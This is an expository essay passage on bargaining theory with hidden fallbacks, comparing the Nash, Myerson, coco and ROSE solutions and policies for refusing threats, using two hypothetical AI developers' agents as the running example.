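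Some combinations of types may be impossible. If Alder's fallback were strong exactly when Birch's was weak, two claims of strength would prove that someone was lying. The mechanism could then threaten to end the talks in that case, and honest companies would never be punished. This works only if both parties are certain that the combination cannot occur and would walk away from a good deal after contradictory claims. Van Damme and Lang show that the exception disappears if the mechanism has to be efficient after every pair of reports, including impossible ones.

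When the Pareto frontier is curved, the result still holds if the fallbacks are independent or if either party has at most two types, but van Damme and Lang give a counterexample with three types on each side. It resembles the case of the two laboratories choosing a release schedule. Each laboratory still values its own favourite at 10 and the other's at 0, but it values the compromise at 7 instead of 8.

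Each laboratory can be weak or one of two strong types, which may differ only in name. A strong laboratory almost always faces a weak one. If one claims to be strong and the other claims to be weak, they use the strong one's favourite schedule with probability one in six and the compromise otherwise. The strong laboratory then expects 7.5 and the weak one about 5.8. If both claim to be weak, they use the compromise.

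If both laboratories claim to be strong, the mechanism compares the strong types they named. It selects the second laboratory's favourite schedule if the types match and the first laboratory's if they differ. A weak laboratory that pretends to be strong cannot predict whether the types will match, so it expects only 5 and is better off telling the truth. Each favourite is on the Pareto frontier, so the outcome counts as efficient once the laboratories know it. But an unpredictable choice between the favourites is worth only 5 to each laboratory, less than the compromise. The mechanism can therefore punish both laboratories for claiming strength without ever choosing an inefficient schedule.

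Limited money can also bend the frontier. In some cases the result still holds if the party that has to pay is rich enough compared with the other. That party may need far more money if it considers some of the other's types unlikely. If the outcome with the largest joint total is a compromise that is neither party's favourite, the result can still have exceptions whatever the two budgets are.

More exceptions are possible with a third developer, unless the fallbacks are independent. In van Damme and Lang's example, three parties usually have the same type, and each wants a different outcome. If all three report the same type, a fair lottery picks one of their favourite outcomes. If only two agree, it picks between those two parties' favourites. A party that lies will usually be the only one reporting its type and get nothing. When reports differ, one type is more often in the majority, so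 it expects slightly more than the other.

In each of these exceptions, the parties must share knowledge of how their fallbacks are related, and the mechanism uses this relationship to make lying unattractive. Rival laboratories with only rough guesses about each other would find it hard to agree on such a mechanism. Van Damme and Lang give more weight to the result for straight frontiers, because theorists often derive solutions for general problems from solutions for straight ones.

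### What the older solutions give up

Long before this result, theorists had proposed solutions for bargaining with private information, and each gives up either efficiency or dependence on the fallback. *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information* (Harsanyi and Selten, 1972) extended Nash's solution with fixed threats. It maximizes the product of the expected gains of all the types, each raised to the power of that type's probability, whereas Nash's solution uses the gains of the two parties. Harsanyi and Selten maximized this product only over the payoffs that certain equilibria of a particular bargaining game could produce. *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2019) reports that Roger Myerson later pointed out that one could maximize the same product over all incentive-compatible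 mechanisms.

For Alder and Birch, this version of the solution maximizes

Alder's gain × √(type-40 Birch's gain) × √(type-70 Birch's gain)

When the two types are equally likely, the maximum happens to be efficient. Birch gets 77.5 whatever its type, and Alder gets 22.5. But if Birch is 80 percent likely to be type 40, the solution gives a type-40 Birch 64 and a type-70 Birch 82, and talks with a type-70 Birch fail 60 percent of the time.

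Myerson proposed a different generalization, the neutral bargaining solution. *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information* (Myerson 1984) derives it from three axioms, one of which is about random dictatorship. Suppose a coin toss decides which party dictates the terms. Under this axiom, the average result of the toss should be a solution if no other incentive-compatible mechanism would be better for some type without being worse for another.

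If Alder wins the toss, it makes its low offer, which gives Alder 35 on average and Birch only its fallback. If Birch wins, it demands 90 whatever its type and leaves Alder with 10. Before the toss, a type-40 Birch therefore expects 65, a type-70 Birch expects 80, and Alder expects 22.5. Each type of Birch expects the same payoff it would get from an equal split of the gains from agreement if everyone could see the fallbacks. But because Birch's fallback is hidden, talks with a type-70 Birch fail half the time, which wastes 5 on average.

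| Solution at even odds | Type-40 Birch | Type-70 Birch | Alder's average | Talks fail if Birch is type 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed total of 70 | 70 | 70 | 30 | Never |
| Harsanyi–Selten | 77.5 | 77.5 | 22.5 | Never |
| Neutral solution | 65 | 80 | 22.5 | Half the time |
| Equal expected gains | 52.5 | 82.5 | 22.5 | Always |

Alder gets the same average under the last three solutions, which differ only in how they treat the two types of Birch. Replacing the neutral solution with a fixed total of 77.5 would end the waste and give a type-40 Birch 12.5 more, but it would give a type-70 Birch 2.5 less. A Birch that already knows it is type 70 would therefore prefer the neutral solution, even though talks sometimes fail under it.

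A third approach, the *ex-ante utilitarian solution*, maximizes the sum of the payoffs that the parties expect before they learn their types. Here, any fixed total for Birch from 70 to 90 achieves the maximum sum of 100. The solution is efficient but ignores the fallback. Van Damme and Lang agree with earlier critics that it doesn't adequately address fairness between different types of the same party, since it counts only their average.

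### Whether the parties would let a deal fail

One could give up efficiency, as Harsanyi, Selten and Myerson were willing to do. Van Damme and Lang disagree if the parties can renegotiate. Suppose a type-70 Birch has just refused Alder's low offer. Alder now knows which type it faces and would rather offer slightly more than 70 than settle for 10. But a type-40 Birch that expects this second offer will refuse the first one too. Alder will then end up with about 30, so the low offer is worth making only if it is final.

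The neutral solution has the same problem as the mechanism that calls off 37.5 percent of talks, because both rely on the parties walking away from a deal they know would benefit them. Van Damme and Lang argue that rational parties who foresee this will not accept such a mechanism. They also consider a small risk of failure just as unsatisfactory as a large one.

This argument is weaker when agents can commit themselves. If Alder's agent could prove that it would make no second offer, a type-40 Birch would have no reason to wait for one, and Alder could use a mechanism that sometimes fails. But the same ability would let Birch's agent commit to sabotage. Van Damme and Lang conclude that bargaining with private information does not yet have a good solution when the parties have little power to commit.

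### Contracts that wait for the facts

The conflict between efficiency and fallbacks disappears if the private information becomes public or verifiable by the time the parties carry out the agreement. De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen study *contingent contracts*, whose terms depend on such information. In their example, a laptop manufacturer and a chip supplier divide the profit from a new machine. The supplier knows whether its chip will be old or new, and the manufacturer knows the same about the other components. Each thinks the other's hardware is equally likely to be old or new. The supplier dislikes risk, and the manufacturer is indifferent to it.

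The table shows how much of the profit the supplier would get, in millions of dollars. The third column gives the Nash solution for each combination separately, as if both sides had known the combination from the start.

| Components and chip | Profit | Nash for each combination | Harsanyi–Selten | Myerson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old components, old chip | 12 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Old components, new chip | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
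| New components, old chip | 9 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| New components, new chip | 15 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

Under the Nash contract, the supplier's payment depends on the manufacturer's components, so the supplier bears an unnecessary risk. The manufacturer could bear that risk without being worse off, and under the other two contracts it does. Under Myerson's solution, the supplier is still paid more if it has a new chip, while under Harsanyi and Selten's it is paid 4 in every case.

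To find out which contract the parties would choose, de Clippel and colleagues model a negotiation in two stages. Each side proposes a contract and then decides whether to insist on it. If neither insists, each proposal has an equal chance of becoming the agreement. If one insists, it probably gets its way, but the talks may break down. If both insist, there is no deal. They study equilibria in which neither side insists. Under fairly mild conditions, as the risk of breakdown when one side insists shrinks towards zero, the only efficient results that remain are Myerson's. They later proved that these results give each type a unique expected payoff, so the two sides would not have to choose between several versions of the solution.

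If Birch's fallback were sure to become verifiable, Alder could promise to pay 45 if the fallback turned out to be 40 and 60 if it turned out to be 70. Birch would get 65 or 80, the same as under the neutral solution, but the talks would never fail. Alder would get 27.5 on average instead of 22.5, so Alder would get the whole benefit of avoiding failed talks.

The manufacturer can inspect a chip when it arrives at the factory. Birch's fallback is harder to verify after the fact, because it is what Birch would have earned alone. If the deal succeeds, Birch doesn't go it alone, so Alder may never find out what that amount was.

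## Which solutions survive when fallbacks are hidden

The coco value has the same problem. Kalai and Kalai extended it to games where the parties have private information, but their procedures for carrying it out depend on facts that become known afterwards.

### The coco value with private information

The extended formula still has two parts. It gives each party half of the largest total the two could expect if they shared everything they knew, then adds or subtracts that party's expected advantage in the contest, where both sides keep their information private and try to get ahead.

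Kalai and Kalai illustrate this with a new version of the hot-dog game. The airport now has 40 customers a day. The beach has 200 if it is sunny and none if it is cloudy, and the two are equally likely. One vendor earns $1 per hot dog and knows the weather in advance. The other earns $2 per hot dog but doesn't know the weather in advance.

If they shared the forecast, the $2 vendor would take the beach on sunny days and the airport on cloudy ones. Together they would earn 440 or 80, an average of 260, so each starts with half of that, 130. In the contest, the $1 vendor goes to the beach only when it is sunny, while the $2 vendor always goes there. Half of the $2 vendor's lead is 50 on sunny days and −20 on cloudy ones, an average of 15. Moving that 15 from the $1 vendor to the $2 vendor leaves them with 115 and 145.

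The shares depend on who has the forecast:

| Who knows the weather | $1 vendor | $2 vendor | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 95 | 145 | 240 |
| Only the $1 vendor | 115 | 145 | 260 |
| Only the $2 vendor | 85 | 175 | 260 |
| Both | 100 | 160 | 260 |

Under the coco value, a forecast never reduces the share of the vendor who receives it. Kalai and Kalai make this a sixth axiom for games with private information and prove that only the coco value satisfies all six. But the other vendor may lose. When only the $2 vendor learns the weather, the $1 vendor gets 10 less than if neither knew. Once one vendor has the forecast, giving it to the other moves 15 between them without changing the total.

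The time of signing determines what the vendors must be able to observe afterwards. If they sign before either has a forecast, they only need to see their actual profits. They agree to share all profits equally, with a fixed payment for the difference in strength. Each vendor then earns half of every extra dollar of combined profit, so neither gains by misreporting a forecast.

For vendors who already have their forecasts, Kalai and Kalai propose sealed envelopes. Each vendor writes down its forecast and the location it commits to using if either refuses to take part. If both take part, they open the envelopes, coordinate their real locations and share the profits equally. The vendor who would have earned less at the locations in the envelopes then pays half the difference to the other. To calculate this, they need to know what each would have earned at any location, even one that neither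 chose. Nobody has to verify the forecasts, and the rules do not use probabilities.

Suppose for now that Birch has no means of sabotage. Half of its lead when it acts alone is 15 for type 40 and 30 for type 70, or 22.5 on average. An agreement signed before Birch learned its type would give it a fixed total of 72.5. If Birch already knows its type, the envelopes should give it 65 as type 40 or 80 as type 70, but this assumes that someone can establish what it would have earned alone. Kalai and Kalai call this kind of assumption "quite demanding". It excludes anything that may stay private forever, such as how much someone enjoys owning a work of art.

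If Birch does have the means of sabotage, its fallback affects the result only if that fallback is above 145. Otherwise, either type would put sabotage in the envelope, because that gives Birch a lead of 135 whatever it could earn alone. Birch gets 117.5 in both cases, so the agents can fix the payment at 97.5. The coco value therefore works with a hidden fallback when one side has a weapon that is powerful enough and visible to everyone.

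### Correcting the coco value for lies

Salamanca (2018), in *On the Values of Bayesian Cooperative Games with Sidepayments*, criticizes the coco value for ignoring incentive compatibility. The coco value assumes that cooperating parties share their information honestly, even if that information affects how much they are owed. It also gives only a party's average payoff before it learns its type, not how much each type should get.

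In Salamanca's example, a seller has a good that is equally likely to be high or low quality, and only the seller knows which. A low-quality good is worth $1 to the seller and $2 to the buyer. A high-quality good is worth $5 to the seller and $6 to the buyer. If the quality became public, they could trade at $1.50 or $5.50 and each gain 50 cents, as the coco value requires. If it stayed hidden, a seller with a low-quality good would claim it was high quality, sell it for $5.50, and gain $4.50.

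Salamanca's alternative builds on Myerson's work and allows only agreements that give no type a reason to lie. It compares gains in *virtual utility*, a scale that exaggerates the difference between a type and the types that are tempted to imitate it. On this scale, the high-quality good is worth $6 to the seller instead of $5. It is also worth $6 to the buyer, so failing to trade it counts as no loss under this solution.

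A seller who reports low quality always trades at $1.50. A seller who reports high quality trades at $6, but only one time in ten. A seller who lied about a low-quality good would therefore gain $5 one time in ten, which averages 50 cents, the same as the certain gain from reporting honestly. On average, the parties lose 45 cents of the $1 they could have gained.

The parties also choose threats, as in Nash's 1953 theory, but each tries to maximize its lead in virtual utility. Salamanca proves that if all private information can be verified when the parties carry out the agreement, their average payoffs match those under the coco value. The Myerson-based solution is therefore a version of the coco value that accounts for lying, although it has no simple formula.

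Taking lies into account does not remove the reward for threats, as Salamanca's conditions show when applied to Alder and Birch (an example not in the paper). Without sabotage, the result is the same as under Myerson's neutral solution, in which half the talks with a type-70 Birch fail. The solution treats this Birch as if its fallback were 90, which with Alder's 10 adds up to the whole 100.

When Birch can threaten sabotage, it makes the same threat whether its fallback is strong or weak, gets 117.5 and always reaches a deal. Without sabotage, a Birch with a strong fallback would lose half its deals because Alder could not trust its claims. The threat would prevent those losses but leave Alder worse off.

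### What the ROSE value needs to know

Diffractor's 2022 post on the ROSE value left open whether the value has a private-information extension like the coco value's, in which no party ever wishes it knew less. It also left open what happens if the parties do not have a common prior. No one seems to have published an answer to either question.

Part of the answer comes from combining the ROSE formulas with van Damme and Lang's theorem on hidden fallbacks. The results about the ROSE value in the rest of this discussion are derived this way. Neither Diffractor nor van Damme and Lang state them, and they concern cases about as simple as Alder and Birch's.

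Alder doesn't need to know about weapons that destroy its utility no matter what Alder does. Suppose Birch may have a button that destroys 0, 500 or 1,000 of Alder's utility, and Birch loses nothing by pressing it. The ROSE value is 60 for Alder and 40 for Birch in all three cases, so Birch gains nothing by exaggerating the button's power, and the agents don't have to agree on how likely each case is.

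The coco value does much worse here. Suppose only Birch knows whether its sabotage would leave Alder at −100 or −1,000. The coco value would give Birch 117.5 or 567.5 respectively, so Birch would always claim to have the more powerful weapon. Refusing some deals would not deter this lie, because Birch's own payoffs, including the 35 it gets if it carries out the sabotage, are the same in both cases. No mechanism that relies on Birch's own report can give Birch more for having the more powerful weapon, even if the parties accept some failed talks.

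Conditional threats are different. If Alder can lock Birch out of its data centre unless Birch cooperates, Alder's ROSE value rises from 60 to as much as 70. If Birch could not check whether Alder had this ability and accepted its word, Alder would claim to have it even if it did not.

The ROSE value also depends on agents reporting their fallbacks honestly. When only Birch can act, the ROSE value gives Birch what Birch could earn alone, which is 40 or 70 depending on its type. An incentive-compatible mechanism that always leads to a deal must give both types the same amount, so the ROSE value cannot be both efficient and incentive compatible here.

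Signing before Birch learned its type would help. The companies could agree to give Birch a fixed total of 55, the average of the two ROSE values. This would be efficient, and Birch would have nothing to report. But the agreement would have to prevent Birch from withdrawing later, because a type-70 Birch could do better alone. The same problem arises whenever Birch's fallback is uncertain. The ROSE value gives Birch no gain over its fallback, so the average is always below its highest possible fallback. The coco average of 72.5 at even odds is enough for both types, but it would fall below 70 if Birch were more than two-thirds likely to be type 40.

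In pure bargaining problems, where neither party can act alone, the ROSE approach shares out the fallbacks differently but meets the same obstacle. Suppose the Pareto frontier is a straight line, scaled so that the payoffs add up to 1, and the fallbacks are *a* and *b*. The first party can demand at most 1 − *b* and the second at most 1 − *a*. Together, these demands exceed the available total by 1 − *a* − *b*. At the ROSE point, each party gives up half of the excess:

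First party's payoff = 1 − *b* − ½(1 − *a* − *b*) = ½(1 + *a* − *b*)

This is also the Nash solution, so van Damme and Lang's theorem rules out an efficient version when fallbacks are hidden, at least if every combination of types is possible.

### When no report is necessary

The formula assumes, as Van Damme and Lang do, that each party would rather walk away than accept the other's favourite outcome. This assumption lets a fallback limit the other side's demands. If every type of both parties would accept the other's favourite outcome, fallbacks limit neither side's demands and do not affect the ROSE point.

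Suppose Alder and Birch have only the project's 100 to divide, and no agreement can leave either with less than 0. If talks fail, Alder would end up at −100 and Birch at either −20 or −60, and only Birch knows which. Each company could demand the full 100, because the other would still prefer 0 to no deal. The ROSE point is 50 each whether Birch's fallback is −20 or −60, so the agents can agree on it without asking Birch anything. If the 100 cannot be divided, they can toss a coin for all of it.

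The Nash solution would still depend on Birch's hidden fallback. It gives both companies the same gain over their fallbacks, so Birch would get 90 if its fallback were −20 and 70 if it were −60. If Birch's fallback were −60, it would therefore pretend that it was −20. The ROSE approach has a clear advantage here because it can be efficient without relying on anyone's honesty.

The advantage disappears if even one possible type would walk away. Suppose Birch's fallback is either −20 or 30. If it is 30, Alder can demand at most 70 while Birch can still demand 100, so the ROSE point gives Alder 35 and Birch 65. If it is −20, they get 50 each, so Birch would now claim a fallback of 30 in either case.

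The two laboratories that must agree on a release schedule could be in the more favourable position. If each would accept its rival's favourite schedule rather than have none, the compromise is one of the ROSE points no matter how bad failure would be, and they can adopt it without revealing their fallbacks. But each would have to be sure that its rival preferred a bad schedule to none, and a rival is unlikely to admit this.

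### What an honest answer costs

When fallbacks do matter, the agents can make Birch tell the truth by sometimes refusing a deal after it claims to be type 70. If *r* is the probability of refusal, a type-40 Birch has no reason to lie as long as

(1 − *r*) × (high total − low total) ≤ *r* × (low total − 40)

Birch gets the high total from a deal after claiming to be type 70, and the low total after claiming to be type 40. The left side is Birch's gain if the lie works, and the right side is its loss if the agents refuse the deal, each multiplied by its probability.

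Under the Nash solution, Birch gains 15 from a successful lie and loses 25 from a refusal, which is why 37.5 percent of talks fail and the average loss is 3.75.

Under the ROSE value, Birch gets 40 or 70, depending on its type. If it is type 40 and successfully claims to be type 70, it gains 30. Like any party left with no surplus, it risks nothing by lying, because a refusal would still leave it with the 40 it would have got by telling the truth. The agents would therefore have to refuse every claim to be type 70, which raises the average loss to 10.

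| Birch's total from a deal, by type | High claims refused | Average loss | Alder's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or 70 (ROSE value) | 100% | 10 | 35 |
| 45 or 75 | 86% | 8.6 | 33.6 |
| 65 or 80 (Nash solution) | 37.5% | 3.75 | 25.6 |
| 70 for both types | 0% | 0 | 30 |

The second row shows that giving Birch a small gain doesn't help much. A type-40 Birch that gets 5 more than its fallback has that 5 to lose, but it could still gain 30 by lying.

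The same rule explains why the buyer in Salamanca's example refuses nine out of ten claims of high quality.

Alder could not avoid the refusals by charging a fee for claiming to be type 70. Both types of Birch value money equally, so a fee large enough to deter a type-40 Birch would hurt a real type-70 Birch just as much. Alder would then have to return the fee through better terms, which would make the lie attractive again. The types differ only in what they get without a deal, so only the risk of no deal can separate them.

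The honest version of the ROSE value wastes the most but gives Alder its best result in the table. It is equivalent to Alder's low final offer, which only a type-40 Birch accepts. A developer in Alder's position could therefore recommend the ROSE value as protection from threats while benefiting from the failed deals.

The companies could avoid the waste by giving Birch 70 whatever its type. This is the stronger type's ROSE value, and a type-40 Birch would get 30 more than its own ROSE value. The payment does not depend on sabotage, so a visible weapon would not increase it. This fixed deal therefore keeps the protection from unconditional threats but not the ROSE value's exact shares.

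### If the parties disagree about the odds

A fixed deal also partly avoids the problem of having no common prior. A total of 70 is at least as good as walking away for both types of Birch, and leaves Alder better off than its own fallback of 10, whatever probabilities the companies assign to the types. They only have to agree on which types are possible. To sign early for the average ROSE value, they would also have to agree on the probabilities, because the average is 55 at even odds but 61 if type 70 has a probability of 70 percent.

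Van Damme and Lang's proof assumes a common prior. If both fallbacks are hidden and the companies disagree sharply about how these are related, an efficient mechanism can make fallbacks count after all. Suppose Alder's fallback is 10 or 20 and Birch's is 40 or 70. Birch is almost certain that both companies are strong or both are weak, while Alder is almost certain that exactly one is strong. The mechanism gives Birch these totals and Alder the rest of the 100:

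| | Birch claims to be weak | Birch claims to be strong |
|---|---|---|
| Alder claims to be weak | 75 | 70 |
| Alder claims to be strong | 70 | 80 |

A strong Birch expects almost 80 and a weak Birch almost 75. Alder expects almost 30 whichever type it is. Given what they believe, neither company can gain by lying, and both get at least their fallbacks in every case. Their expectations add up to more than 100 because they are, in effect, betting on how their fallbacks are related. At least one company is wrong about the odds, and its rival's willingness to bet might make it start to doubt its own beliefs.

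Kalai and Kalai give a more practical example. Two professional wrestlers will compete for $1,000, and will share a $500 bonus if they choreograph the match and put on a good show. Each may have private reasons to think he would win a real fight, so they cannot agree on how to divide the money. Instead, they hold a real fight in private, then choreograph the public match and give $1,250 to the winner of the private fight and $250 to the loser. If the private fight is a fair test of who would have won a real public match, these payments match the coco value on average, whatever each wrestler believed beforehand.

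The test works because the wrestlers can fight in private without giving up the bonus. Alder and Birch would need a way to test what Birch could earn alone without giving up the gains from a deal. A small pilot project might provide some evidence, but Birch would have a reason to make the pilot look more profitable than the full project would be.

### Making a high fallback plausible

A fixed deal that never fails has to satisfy the strongest type of Birch that Alder considers possible, so Birch has a reason to influence what Alder believes. Suppose Birch hires a few well-known engineers and announces a solo project that might be worth 85. If Alder cannot rule this out, Birch's total must rise from 70 to at least 85, even if Birch could earn only 40 alone. Birch would be willing to spend up to 15 to create this impression.

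When everyone can see the fallbacks, the ROSE value rewards Birch only for actually improving what it can earn alone, but when they are hidden, Birch may gain as much by convincingly faking an improvement. Although the ROSE value removes the reason to build unconditional weapons in both cases, hidden fallbacks may lead Birch to put some of that effort into announcements and staged alternatives instead. Van Damme and Lang's theorem does not establish how much effort would shift, because in their model the parties do not choose their fallbacks or influence each other's beliefs about them.

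Alder can protect itself by accepting a small risk of failure. If it thinks there is a 1 percent chance that Birch could earn 85, it can keep offering a total of 70. The offer then fails 1 percent of the time, and each failure leaves Alder with 10 instead of 30, so Alder loses 0.2 on average. It would lose 15 by offering 85 to satisfy the unlikely type. As long as the offer is final, Alder would do better to raise it to 85 only if it thought the chance was above 75 percent.

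Alder again has difficulty making its offer final, because if Birch refused 70, Alder would be tempted to offer slightly more than 85. A remote possibility is therefore worth almost nothing to Birch if Alder's agent can walk away, and 15 if it can't.

If both companies make high fallbacks plausible, there may be no fixed deal that satisfies both in every case. Suppose it is common knowledge that only one company can be strong, so the fallbacks are either 20 for Alder and 40 for Birch, or 10 for Alder and 85 for Birch. Without a deal, the companies would earn a total of 60 or 95, so an agreement worth 100 is better in both cases. But a fixed deal would have to give Alder at least 20 and Birch at least 85, which adds up to 105.

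Van Damme and Lang prove that, in such a case, no individually rational mechanism can be efficient after every possible pair of reports. The companies would then have to rely on the threat that the talks will end if their claims contradict each other.

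## Refusing threats when a threat and an honest fallback look alike

Suppose Birch has already bound its agent to sabotage Alder unless Alder brings Birch's total to 117.5. The ROSE value cannot stop Birch's agent, so Alder's protection depends on how its own agent responds.

### Why an agent would refuse

Once the threat has arrived, giving in looks better because it leaves Alder with −17.5 rather than −100. The case for refusing depends on comparing the policies Alder could adopt before it hears from Birch, as updateless decision theory recommends. If Birch expects Alder to give in, it will make the threat every time, and Alder will always end with −17.5. If Birch expects Alder to refuse, the threat would bring Birch only 35, less than the 40 it gets under the ROSE value. Birch then has no reason to threaten, and Alder keeps 60.

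Some opponents might go ahead anyway, out of spite or miscalculation, and Alder would lose 160 each time. Refusing is still the better policy if fewer than about 48 percent of opponents do this.

Alder has to refuse reliably, because a refused threat leaves Birch only 5 worse off. Birch gets a certain 40 if it makes no threat. If it does threaten, it gets 117.5 when Alder gives in and 35 when Alder refuses. Birch therefore does better on average by threatening if Alder gives in more than about 6 percent of the time, so an agent that refused nine times out of ten would still attract threats.

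An agent that refuses threats also has to recognize them. A bank that repossesses a house after missed payments wants its money back, and would repossess whatever it expected the borrower to do. A borrower who refused on principle to respond to such warnings would lose the house. The bank's letter may read just like an extortionist's, and only the sender's payoffs and reasons distinguish the two letters.

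An opponent can try to hide those reasons. A driver should swerve to avoid a falling boulder, because a policy of refusing to swerve wouldn't make boulders less likely to fall. Opponents therefore have a reason to seem equally impossible to deter, for example by sending a representative with no authority to change the terms. Defenders of refusal reply that an agent should refuse to give in to anything that someone set up to influence it, even something that can no longer change course. This is sound in principle, but the agent has to find out who set it up and why.

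### When both sides committed first

Alder wants to refuse regardless of what Birch does, so that Birch will adapt to it. Birch likewise wants to threaten regardless of Alder's policy, so that Alder will adapt. If both succeed, Birch carries out the sabotage and they end with −100 and 35, as when neither driver swerves in the game of Chicken.

Checking who spoke first doesn't resolve this. Each company can say that it chose its policy long ago because it foresaw what the other would try, and that the other's policy came second. Potential victims might benefit from agreeing to refuse together, since each refusal discourages threats against all of them. Other differences favour the threatener. The clash leaves Alder 160 worse off than the ROSE deal and Birch only 5 worse off, so Birch can risk it much more often.

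### Refusing some of the time

Under Yudkowsky's rule, an agent accepts unfair demands some of the time, rather than always or never. An agent that considers half of 100 fair accepts a demand for 60 with a probability just under 5/6, and a demand for 90 with a probability just under 5/9, so anyone who demands more than half gets less than 50 on average.

A simpler rule is to accept any offer with a probability equal to the share offered. This also makes 50 the most profitable demand, but it loses far more deals. The agent would accept an offer of 40 only 40 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent under Yudkowsky's rule.

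The same idea applies to threats if the acceptance probability stays just below

(fair payoff − payoff if refused) ÷ (payoff demanded − payoff if refused)

where all the payoffs are the threatener's. Suppose that in a game of Chicken a driver gains 5 by going straight while the other swerves, loses 100 in a crash, and would expect 2 from a fair coin toss. A driver who faces an opponent committed to going straight can swerve 97 percent of the time and still leave the opponent worse off than the toss would have.

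The graded rule helps Alder very little against Birch. If Alder considers 40 fair, it can give in only 6 percent of the time, which raises its average payoff from −100 to about −95. The rule preserves most deals when carrying out a threat would greatly reduce the threatener's own payoff, but sabotage reduces Birch's by only 5.

The result also depends on what each side considers fair. If Alder thought that Birch deserved the 65 it gets from an equal split, Alder could give in up to 36 percent of the time. Two honest agents with different ideas of fairness will refuse some of each other's offers, and it is unclear whether they should revise those ideas after many refusals. Revising them gives others a reason to refuse more often, but an agent that never does may keep losing deals, and the losses could be large in negotiations more complicated than dividing a sum of money.

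### The 1-in-32 calculation

The formula requires Alder to know what Birch gets if Alder refuses. Suppose that sabotage is normally worth 35 to Birch, but with probability *r* it is worth 45, perhaps because Birch would win some of Alder's customers. When it is worth 45, sabotage is an honest fallback. Only Birch knows which value applies, and it has not bound its agent to anything.

Alder can hold its offer at a total of 40 for Birch. If sabotage is worth 35, Birch accepts and Alder gets 60. If it is worth 45, Birch refuses, carries out the sabotage and leaves Alder with −100. Alternatively, Alder can concede a total of 45, which Birch accepts in either case, and keep 55. Conceding is better on average if

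55 > 60(1 − *r*) − 100*r* = 60 − 160*r*

which is true when *r* is above 1/32, or about 3 percent. A strict policy of refusal is therefore the wrong one here unless Alder is at least 97 percent sure that the sabotage is only a threat.

The concession is small because the ROSE value is continuous. In this example, Alder loses one dollar for each dollar by which it overestimates Birch's best independent option, so mistaking 35 for 45 costs it 5. Under the equal split, which is not continuous, the same mistake would cost Alder 57.5.

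Even with continuity, offering slightly too little can cause a large loss. If sabotage is worth 40.02 to Birch and Alder offers a total of 40.01, Birch turns down the deal and Alder ends with −100. An agent unsure of the other side's payoffs should therefore add a margin to its offer.

The size of the harm also matters again. If sabotage would leave Alder at −1,000, conceding is better once *r* exceeds about 0.5 percent. More destructive power still doesn't increase the amount the ROSE value assigns to Birch, but it reduces the doubt needed to make Alder concede.

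### Agents built to value harm

So far, *r* has been a fact about Birch's business. But Birch's developers could also change *r* by training their agent to value sabotage for its own sake, which would turn a threat into a fallback. The ROSE value gives such an agent as much as it values the sabotage, as long as that is more than the 40 it could get by acting alone.

| Value the agent puts on sabotage | ROSE value (Alder, Birch) | Coco value (Alder, Birch) | Alder should concede if the chance that this is real exceeds |
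|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 55, 45 | −22.5, 122.5 | 3% |
| 60 | 40, 60 | −30, 130 | 12.5% |
| 100 | 0, 100 | −50, 150 | 37.5% |
| 200 | −100, 200 | −100, 200 | 100% |

Birch gets less under the ROSE value than under the coco value until the agent's taste for sabotage reaches 200. However, above 40 the ROSE value rewards each extra dollar of that taste with a full dollar, and the coco value with 50 cents. The developer collects the reward in money and, if Alder pays, no sabotage takes place. If Alder refuses, the agent gets what it wants and its developer still earns 35, only 5 less than by acting alone. (Training can also work defensively, by giving an agent a harmless *surrogate goal* for others to threaten.)

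A consistent refuser would treat this agent as a threat, because its developer gave it the preference in order to influence others. A developer that expected this response would have no reason to train the agent. But Alder would need to know how the preference arose, and a rival guards its training records closely. An agent that wants Alder's customers and an agent trained to enjoy the damage may behave the same way. If the trained agent already exists, Alder would also suffer the sabotage if it refused.

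Birch may find it cheaper to make its agent only appear to value harm. Alder cannot deter this by sometimes refusing a deal, because a pretender that is refused still gets its fallback of 40, which is all an honest agent would get. Birch would therefore spend up to 5 to convince Alder that sabotage was worth 45 to Birch, and up to 60 to convince Alder that it was worth 100. Larger claims need stronger evidence, as the last column shows. Alder can dismiss a claim of 100 unless it thinks the claim has more than a 37.5 percent chance of being true.

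### Pretending to be stubborn

If the companies expect to negotiate repeatedly, Alder might use the first negotiation as a test. Suppose they will negotiate ten times with the same payoffs. If Alder concedes every time, it loses 50 in total. If it holds at 40 the first time, it loses nothing when sabotage is worth 35, but when sabotage is worth 45 it loses 160 in that negotiation and 5 in each of the nine later ones. The test looks worthwhile if *r* is below about 24 percent.

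But a Birch that values sabotage at 35 can cheat on this test. It carries out the sabotage once, loses 5, and collects an extra 5 in each of the next nine negotiations. The theory of reputation in bargaining covers this kind of imitation.

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, study two parties who divide a fixed sum and lose by waiting. Each has some chance of being obstinate, meaning it always demands the same share and never accepts less. An ordinary party starts by imitating an obstinate one. When both sides can make offers frequently, the talks become a war of attrition in which each party either sticks to its first demand or gives in completely. If neither has given in by a certain time, each can be sure the other is obstinate.

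Demanding more is a disadvantage in this contest. Suppose one party demands 50 of 100 and an equally impatient rival demands 60. The rival would get 50 by giving in, while the first party would get only 40, so the rival loses more by waiting. To keep the rival willing to wait, the first party has to be more likely to give in at any moment. Each moment that it doesn't is then stronger evidence that it never will, so its reputation for obstinacy grows faster. The two reputations can reach certainty together only if the rival sometimes gives in at the start. By Abreu and Gul's formulas, it does so about 60 percent of the time if each party has a 1 percent chance of being obstinate, and about 94 percent of the time if the chance is one in a million.

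Abreu and Gul show that delay disappears as obstinacy becomes rare. If there are many kinds of obstinate party to imitate, equally patient parties end up with equal shares. The result involves no threats, because nothing happens to either side while they wait except that time passes.

Threats matter again when the parties can act during the talks. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, let each side choose both a demand and an action to keep taking until they agree. Without stubborn types, almost any efficient division could be an equilibrium. Adding a tiny chance of stubbornness on each side leaves only the division from Nash's 1953 theory of chosen threats. A party can secure almost its whole Nash share by demanding that share, accepting nothing less and carrying out the Nash threat in the meantime. This remains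 true when the stubborn types follow complicated strategies that respond to the other side's actions.

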